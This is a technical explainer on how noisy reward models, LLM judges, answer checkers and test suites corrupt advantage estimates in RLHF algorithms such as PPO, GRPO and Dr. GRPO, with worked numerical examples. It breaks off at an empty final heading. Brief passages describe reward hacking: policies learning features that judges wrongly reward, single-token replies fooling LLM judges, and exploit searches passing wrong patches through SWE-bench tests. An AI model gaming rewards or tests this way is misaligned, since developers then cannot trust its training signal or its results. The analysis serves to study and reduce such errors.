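# Reward-model noise in reinforcement learning from human feedback and the collapse of advantage estimates

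## How a reward becomes an advantage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores from a second network, the reward model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, so its scores are estimates of what people would prefer, and they are often wrong. "Reward-model noise" includes both random errors and errors that lean consistently in one direction.

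Before updating the weights, training code converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. An error in the score can leave the advantages at zero, make them noisy, or assign them to the wrong part of the response.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's first use of RLHF in a product. Labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to maximise the reward model's score. OpenAI used human judgment because simple automatic metrics did not fully capture the behaviour it wanted. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several training stages.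 Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses it alongside a newer kind of training that uses the same algorithms but relies on an automatic check to decide whether an answer is right.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a school maths problem. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible response, and the training code samples eight responses from it. A verifier, here a program that compares the final answer with the known one, gives each response a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average reward is 0.5. This average is the baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward on this problem. Subtracting it from each reward gives the simplest form of advantage, which is +0.5 for each right response and −0.5 for each wrong one. The optimiser takes a small step that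 makes the four right responses more likely and the four wrong ones less likely, and then the training code samples new responses from the slightly changed policy. A run repeats this over thousands of batches of prompts, sometimes millions.

For a single response y to a prompt x, the step has this shape:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely, and A is the advantage. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. An advantage of 2 gives a gradient twice as large as an advantage of 1.

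A language model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the step acts on each token separately, and each token needs its own advantage. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they obtain it.

### Why training subtracts a baseline

The formula does not require a baseline. With unlimited samples, multiplying by the raw reward would give the same result, but with few samples it is much worse. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the better one earns 9 and the worse one 7. With raw rewards, sampling the better response moves the policy 4.5 units towards it, while sampling the worse one moves the policy 3.5 units towards the worse one. The average is half a unit in the right direction, but half of the individual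 steps go the wrong way. With a baseline of 8 subtracted, the better response has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, and sampling either moves the policy half a unit towards the better response. The baseline here removes the variation between steps without changing their average.

That the average stays the same is a general fact. Multiply any number b by ∇ log π(y | x) and average over the responses that the policy samples:

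Σ π(y | x) · b ∇ log π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b therefore does not bias the update, however poor it is, as long as it does not depend on which response was sampled. A poor baseline does mean that training needs more samples. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the true advantage, the expected reward after an action minus the expected reward before it, gives almost the lowest variance possible. In practice the true advantage is unknown, so training has to estimate it.

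### Baselines from a group of responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average of the group, as in the maths problem above, and adds one operation. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, define the advantage of response i in a group of G responses as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same Aᵢ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation together make up group normalisation.

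With four right answers out of eight, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With one right answer out of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The lone success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here one large positive number balances seven small negative ones. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives slightly smaller values, +2.47 and −0.35.)

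Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to the division and dropped it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | GRPO, right / wrong | Dr. GRPO, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
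| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

Using the group mean as the baseline is harmless, even though it includes the response's own reward and so seems to break the condition that the baseline must not depend on the response. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group mean is equivalent to subtracting the mean reward of the other responses, up to a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, which the learning rate absorbs.

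Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximises. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update on one prompt equals a contrast between right and wrong responses multiplied by σ, the group's standard deviation, under GRPO, and by σ² under Dr. GRPO. If the contrast is held fixed, a prompt with one success in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split prompt does under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest where p is close to 0 or 1. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that problems the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update size under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO.

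Liu and colleagues treat the extra weight as a bias, but Lambert points out that a problem with one success among many failures may be a hard case worth learning from. That argument assumes the success is real, and reward errors can make a failure look like a success.

Liu and colleagues also removed a second division, by response length. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. In their experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing both divisions made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about where it was. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, and the effect on accuracy again looks small. Two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% after 80 steps,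 against 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO. The larger gain is about the size of the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs, so it could be run-to-run variation, and 80 steps is a short test.

### Baselines from a value model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used in 2022, does not need a group. It gets its baseline from a value model, also known as a critic: a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the expected reward from each point in a response. Developers often start it from a copy of the reward model. Write sₜ for the prompt plus all tokens before token t, and V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction at that point. The one-step error is

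δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward that arrives with token t and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, so rₜ is zero until the last token if one leaves out the KL penalty described below. With γ = 1, then, δₜ in mid-response is just the change in the critic's prediction after one more token. A token that makes a good outcome look more likely has a positive δₜ.

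Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the current error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum reaches. At λ = 0, the advantage is δₜ alone. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ).

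A made-up four-token response shows the difference. It ends with a reward of 0, and γ is 1. The critic's value estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after the first token, and falls to 0.2 after the second.

| Token | V(sₜ) | δₜ (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.58 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
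| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

According to the critic's estimates, the second token was the mistake. At λ = 0, that token gets most of the negative advantage, and the first token's advantage is positive. At λ = 1, the first token's advantage is nearly as negative as the second's. GRPO would give all four tokens the same advantage.

Low values of λ look better in the table only because the critic's estimates there are taken as correct. At λ = 1 the estimate stays unbiased however bad the critic is, but its variance is high because each token's advantage depends on everything that happens later in the response. Below 1 the variance falls, but the critic's mistakes bias the update. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem, because more samples average out variance but not bias. Setting the discount factor γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic. According to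 Lambert, nearly all RLHF code sets γ to 1, and 0.95 is a common default for λ.

GRPO exists partly because a good critic is hard to train. Shao and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the critic. It is a second large network that takes up memory and computation, and it should predict accurately at every token, which is hard to learn when only the last token is scored.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

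PPO and GRPO both use clipping to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which takes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the response was sampled. If the advantage is positive, clipping stops the update from raising the token's probability further once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, it stops the update from lowering the probability further once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. ε is typically 0.2. Clipping has no effect in runs that take only one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

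The KL penalty restrains the policy's drift over the whole run. It grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy from before reinforcement learning. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

Both restraints bound the distance that the policy travels. Neither depends on whether the advantages point the right way.

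### How advantages fail

If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that training step. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. In the strict sense, "advantage collapse" refers only to this case.

Advantages can also consist mostly of noise. Suppose that eight responses are equally good, but a reward model happens to score four of them at 0.51 and four at 0.49. Group normalisation turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same values that four successes and four failures produced in the maths problem. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of +0.01 and −0.01. With either method, the logs would show advantages that differ between responses but carry no information about their quality.

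An advantage can also be correct for a response as a whole but wrong for some of its tokens. A solution may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. GRPO gives all ten the same negative advantage, so it discourages the correct steps along with the mistake. PPO can in principle give the steps different advantages, but their accuracy depends on its critic's predictions, and a critic trained on faulty rewards may cause a correct step to get the negative advantage.

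Policy collapse affects the model rather than the advantage estimates. Over a number of steps, the policy loses much of its ability, or its output degenerates. Zero advantages do not cause this by themselves, because a group whose advantages are all zero contributes no policy gradient. Noisy or misplaced advantages may contribute to it, as may causes unrelated to rewards. In one such case that Lambert describes, the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and the mismatch can compound into instability.

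Papers use the word "collapse" for vanishing, noisy or misplaced advantages, and also for the decline of the policy itself. A claim that a method "prevents collapse" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was measured. For example, a method can remove every group whose advantages are all zero and still train on noise.

### Learned rewards and checkable answers

The estimators use the same formulas whatever the source of the rewards. Shao and colleagues, for example, ran GRPO on maths problems with a learned reward model. However, the source of the rewards greatly affects the errors.

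Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, by minimising

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is here the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Add 5 to every score for a given prompt and the loss stays the same, so a single score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Subtracting a baseline removes any such constant. Shao and colleagues mention this fit between comparative rewards and group-relative advantages as a point in GRPO's favour. The scores are also continuous, so exact ties are rare, and the group's standard deviation can be tiny without being zero.

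A verifier typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its scores have meaning on their own. Verifiers also make mistakes, but someone can count these by checking the scores against the correct answers. Ties are common because a policy often gets all eight attempts right or all eight wrong.

The two settings also differ in their use of the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those it was trained on, and Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to those responses. They see no need for this with a rule-based verifier, so they omit the penalty. Lambert reports that many projects that train reasoning models also omit it.

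Experiments on reward noise tend to use tasks with checkable answers because the experimenter needs to know the true reward. With maths problems, a researcher can flip a chosen share of correct marks, train a model on the result, and test it against the real answers to measure how much damage that amount of noise does. For helpfulness or tone, the true reward is the judgement people would make on reflection. People disagree about that, asking them is expensive, and replacing them with another reward model introduces that model's errors.

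The arithmetic of advantages carries over fully to reward models, because it depends only on the formulas. A finding that training still worked with a certain share of marks flipped carries over much less easily. Randomly flipped marks produce independent errors, which partly cancel over many samples. But a reward model that consistently overrates a certain kind of answer makes the same error every time that kind of answer appears, so taking more samples does not reduce the error.

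## How rewards come to be wrong or ambiguous

A reward model learns from people's choices, so its errors begin with errors in those choices. When OpenAI collected comparisons for its first instruction-following models in 2022, the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

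Later agreement figures range widely, partly because researchers count agreement in different ways. *TaP* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between human annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas picked opposite winners in 10% of cases but gave the same verdict in only 44%. In the rest, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time, rising to 73.9% where they had first called it much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If underlying preferences did not change and every mismatch was a switch to the other response, a 20% chance of error in each answer would produce the 68.0% agreement,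 since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and some mismatches may have been moves to a tie.

Most disagreement between annotators has causes other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of all pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Differing preferences about length contributed to 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24%.

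Reward models do not capture this disagreement. Developers usually train them on the majority's choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting models scored the two responses in a contested pair about as far apart as the two in a pair that people agreed on. Training on every annotator's label instead did not fix this.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing purely random answers should not have moved the mean so far, so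 the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction.

### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

Training a reward model adds errors of its own. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. Because of chance in the training process, the ten gave widely different scores to one short, factual answer about who created Superman.

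Reward models make more errors as responses differ more from their training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that a conventional reward model ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly on data like its training set, 91.8% when the wording shifted, and 56.3% in a different domain. Guessing would score 50%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a newer kind of response that draws on stored facts about the user. Existing reward models predicted users' choices with 58.8% accuracy on average, against 72.8% for a model trained on such choices. The test included only comparisons in which the user strongly preferred one response, so near-ties do not explain the low figure.

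The reward model typically learns from the starting model's responses, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it loses accuracy as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Even unlimited data from the starting model may not solve this problem. New prompts can also cause errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's own dataset because other prompts often led to misleading rewards and unstable training. It also found that larger reward models were more resilient.

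A judge does not always become less accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's stated probabilities with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy produced in each run. The calibrated judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an uncalibrated judge, and the calibrated judge's error stayed flat over training. This check relied on an answer key, and no equivalent exists for helpfulness.

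Ranking accuracy is also only a rough guide to how a reward model will affect training. It counts every misranked pair as equally bad, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy often correlates poorly with the trained policy's performance.

### Judges, answer checkers and tests

Different kinds of verifier tend to err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones.

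A model judge can also accept a response with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and openings like "Thought Process:". GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report average false positive rates across the ten responses of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These are old models, and judges that the researchers had trained to reject such responses almost never accepted them.

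Judges' verdicts are also partly random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge run repeatedly on the same comparison was consistent 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Repeated runs cannot remove a judge's bias, and adding judges has limited benefit because their errors overlap. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine frontier judges were together worth about two independent votes.

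Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default configuration, which could reject a correct expression because a full stop followed it. Real responses do not contain these variations at the same rates, so Xin's percentages are not the error rates to expect in training.

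*TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, formatting and notation caused most wrongful rejections of real responses. In its audit, 38.5% of rejected responses were correct. This differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of *correct* responses that a checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi put that rate at 7% to 14% for rule-based checkers in mathematics, and at 42% to 65% for general science questions.

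Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, but never when it was smaller.

For code, the verifier is a set of tests, and a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on these tests and checked the rewarded programs against a second suite of about 105 tests per task. In one model family, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the second suite, but only 47.57% of them were actually wrong. Flaws in the test suites accounted for much of the rest, so counting failures on extra tests overstates the false positives. Tests for larger tasks can also be exploited. Gupta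 and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which a program that searched for exploits got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks where an exploit exists, and an ordinary policy may rarely find one.

### Labels from a majority vote

If there is no answer key, training can treat the policy's most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (2025) did this on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

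The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because most rewards in a group can be correct even when they favor a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 5 and eight responses give 7, 7, 5, 2, 3, 9, 11 and 14. The most common answer is 7, so the two 7s receive a reward of 1 and the other six responses receive 0. Five of the eight rewards are correct, since 2, 3, 9, 11 and 14 are wrong answers, but training on this group makes 7 more likely and 5 less likely.

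*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The policy's most common answer may be wrong, in which case more samples only confirm it. Or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer, and more samples make this less likely.

### The flip model for right-or-wrong rewards

The usual formal model treats an error as a flip of the true reward. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r̃ be the observed reward. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that an incorrect response receives 1. The false negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that a correct response receives 0. We assume for now that nothing else about the response affects these rates.

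A wrong response then has an expected observed reward of ρ⁺, and a right one has 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both:

E[r̃ | r] = ρ⁺(1 − r) + (1 − ρ⁻)r = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r = ρ⁺ + Jr

The factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is Youden's index. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the average observed reward is ρ⁺ + Jp. Subtracting this baseline gives

(ρ⁺ + Jr) − (ρ⁺ + Jp) = J(r − p)

Without errors, the advantage would be r − p. With errors, the false positive rate cancels as a constant term, leaving the correct advantage multiplied by J. When J = 1, the reward is perfect. When J = 0, right and wrong responses receive the same average reward, and when J is negative, wrong responses receive more on average. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which introduces another factor.

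Gupta and Joshi report both error rates for the verifiers below, from which J follows.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, tested on artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

With the model judge, the expected advantages for a policy that is right half the time would shrink from +0.5 and −0.5 to about +0.25 and −0.25. The variance of the reward would barely change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the variance of the observed reward is μ(1 − μ), where μ is its mean, which gives 0.24 here, against 0.25 for a perfect verifier. With advantages half as large and nearly the same variance, training needs roughly four times as many samples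 for an equally clear estimate.

El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates differ from prompt to prompt, which matters a great deal for majority votes. In the example above, two of the seven wrong responses received 1, so ρ⁺ is 2/7. The only right response received 0, so ρ⁻ is 1. J for that prompt is therefore −2/7, although most of its rewards were correct. The average J over all prompts can be positive even when training on some of them reinforces the wrong answer.

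### The additive model for scores

For a reward model's continuous scores, a flip is the wrong description. Banerjee and colleagues instead write the observed score as the true quality plus an error:

observed score = true quality + e, where e has mean 0 and variance τ²

The errors in a reward model's scores can be modelled as normally distributed and independent between responses, with a variance that may differ from one response to another. If every error has the same standard deviation τ, the error in the difference between two scores has variance 2τ². The reward model then ranks two responses correctly with probability Φ(d / (τ√2)), where d is the true difference in quality and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is 92% when d is twice τ, 76% when d equals τ, and 53% when d is a tenth of τ.

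The assumption of independence is weak because two responses with the same structure and tone probably share much of their error. Repeated calls to the reward model don't normally produce a new e either, since a training run normally uses one frozen model, which gives the same response the same wrong score every time. The scores in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment differed because they came from ten models.

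### Ambiguity

An error presupposes a right answer that the reward missed. Ambiguity is a different problem, and it has two forms.

Two responses are ambiguous to a reward model when their true quality differs by less than τ, the typical size of its error. One may be better, but the model won't reliably score it higher. A more accurate reward model has a smaller τ, so fewer pairs are ambiguous to it.

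A comparison is ambiguous to people when about half of them prefer each response. A better reward model does not help in this case, because there is no majority preference to learn. An accurate model would score the two responses equally, and training that favours either one imposes a preference that people in general do not have.

The two problems can produce identical labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a person first forms a true preference, and that distraction or some other outside factor may then flip the recorded label. If p is the probability of truly preferring response A and ε the probability of a flip, the probability that the label favours A is

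(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

This is the flip model with both error rates equal to ε, so J = 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, the label is random regardless of which response the person prefers. Xu and colleagues call the flips instance-dependent because ε differs between pairs. They estimate ε from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the difference between the two rewards.

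Suppose that 60% of labels favour A. People may truly divide 60 to 40, with no labels flipped. Or 75% may prefer A while 30% of labels flip, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Asking more people once each cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again can help, because stable differences in taste reappear and random slips usually do not. In Xu and colleagues' model, the noise comes from outside factors. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the apparent noise is taste, and that correcting it would erase real disagreement.

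### Kinds of noise

An error rate alone is a poor predictor of harm in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

Reward errors can be random or systematic. Random errors are independent of the prompt and the response, given whether the response is correct. Systematic errors depend on some feature, such as a stock phrase or a number format. A policy can learn to produce that feature and get undeserved reward, but it cannot cause random errors.

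Errors can also be independent or shared across a group of responses. Subtracting the baseline removes an error that shifts every score by the same amount, but if all the binary rewards in a group are flipped, every advantage changes sign. Errors from rule-based checkers are partly shared. In one study in the survey, their failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this.

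Reward errors also differ in whether they persist. Many experiments redraw the noise each time they score a response, so a response that wrongly earns a reward once may not earn it again. A weak test suite, however, passes the same buggy program every time, and Zhang designed the 2026 study of leaky test suites around such persistent errors.

Noise can be symmetric, with equal false positive and false negative rates, or one-sided. In the flip model, a verifier that accepts 20% of incorrect answers has the same J as one that rejects 20% of correct answers, but false positives tend to harm training more.

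| Source of error | Usual direction | Same response scored again | Errors within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips added in an experiment | Often symmetric | Often a new error | Independent, unless the experimenter flips whole groups |
| Frozen reward model | Either | Same error | Probably similar for similar responses |
| Model judge | Mostly accepts wrong answers | Verdict sometimes changes | Similar for responses with the same stock phrase |
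| Rule-based answer checker | Mostly rejects right answers | Same error | Partly correlated |
| Test suite | Mostly accepts wrong programs | Same error | Same for programs with the same bug |
| Majority vote | Both, when the majority is wrong | Depends on the other samples | All share one label |

A reward source's error rates can change as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but a verifier could similarly miss a larger share of wrong responses as a policy improves during training.

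## What a wrong reward does to advantages computed within a group

The mean and standard deviation of a group depend on every reward in it, so an error in one reward changes the advantage of every response. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a group of eight, that answer gets credit it does not deserve. The group's mean also rises, so any right answers get less credit and the remaining wrong answers get a larger penalty.

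### One false success among eight responses

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. They focused on responses that reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning and are rewarded because the checker examines only the answer, but the same calculation applies to any false positive. They cite an earlier finding that models reasoned faultily in 3.5% to 51.8% of correctly answered problems, depending on the benchmark.

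The table shows GRPO's advantages with and without the verifier's error in two groups of eight. In the first, the verifier marks four responses as successes, one of them wrongly. In the second, it marks only one, also wrongly.

| Observed successes | Responses | With the error | Without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The false success | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 4 | Three real successes | +1.00 each | +1.29 each |
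| 4 | Four failures | −1.00 each | −0.77 each |
| 1 | The false success | +2.65 | 0 |
| 1 | Seven failures | −0.38 each | 0 |

Shen and colleagues measure the damage by adding up the absolute changes over all eight responses. The total is 3.55 with four observed successes and 5.29 with one, a difference of 49%. The paper itself prints 3.32 and 5.31 and speaks of an increase of up to 60%, but its own formula gives the smaller gap. (For a single observed success, the formula for the true advantages reads zero divided by zero. All eight true rewards are 0 in that case, so the true advantages are 0 as well.)

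In both groups, the false success accounts for half of the total change, because advantages sum to zero with or without the error and those of the other seven responses all move in the opposite direction. The total is smallest with four or five observed successes and grows towards both extremes, reaching 4.22 with two or seven and 5.29 with one or eight. With eight observed successes, the false success is the group's only failure, and its advantage is zero when it should have been −2.65.

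Dividing by the standard deviation causes this dependence on the group's make-up. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so one false positive in a group of eight raises its own advantage by 7/8 and lowers each of the other seven by 1/8. The total absolute change is 1.75, however many successes the verifier reports.

### Why rare successes are fragile

A lone success gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If that reward is wrong, the group has no other rewarded response to offset it, and the whole update makes a wrong answer more likely. In the group with four observed successes, one wrong reward still leaves three real successes that move the policy in the right direction.

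A lone success is also more likely to be false. Shen and colleagues assume that each mark flips with the same probability ε, and estimate the true share of right answers from the observed share:

true share ≈ (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The flip model from the previous section can be solved for the true success rate. If ε is 10%, an observed share of one success in eight implies a true share of about 3%, and only 22.5% of the observed successes would be real. An observed share of four in eight implies a true share of 50%, and 90% of the observed successes would be real. These figures treat the share among eight samples as the long-run share, which is a crude approximation for such a small group, but the contrast is large enough to remain despite it.

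When the policy cannot solve a prompt at all, a perfect verifier gives all eight responses a reward of 0, and the prompt contributes nothing. If 10% of rewards are flipped at random, 38% of such groups contain exactly one false success, so prompts that should have no effect produce some of the largest advantages in the batch.

If a checker wrongly rejects the only correct answer in a group of eight (a false negative), every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that answer. A lone false positive is worse because it teaches the policy to favor a wrong answer.

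### One score that is far too high

A reward model's score can be wrong by any amount, whereas a right-or-wrong reward can be off by at most 1. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which group normalisation turns into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the reward model instead gives the worst response 21, the advantages become +1.72, −0.70, −0.57 and −0.45. Training then discourages the best response and barely distinguishes the three correctly scored responses from one another.

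Raising the false score further would barely change the advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), however large the error. As the false score grows, its advantage approaches that limit, and every other response's advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). Group normalisation therefore limits the effect of an extreme error but spreads it over the whole group. Dr. GRPO has no such limit and would give the same false score an advantage of +13.5, so for isolated extreme errors, dividing by the standard deviation is safer unless the training code clips the scores.

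Before normalisation, *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the score is, and limits how much unreliable scores affect the baseline.

### Near-ties

Suppose a reward model scores four responses at 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 produce the same advantages. Group normalisation discards the spread of the scores, so we cannot tell from the advantages whether the differences between responses were large or negligible.

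*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, works out the extreme case, in which seven of eight responses get equal rewards and the eighth gets slightly more. However small the difference, the advantages are the same as if the eighth response were right and the other seven wrong.

In that paper's setting, the rewards depend on shares estimated from a limited number of people. If 100 people answer and split evenly, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.05. When two responses differ by less than that, who happened to answer can decide which one gets the positive advantage.

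### How dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise

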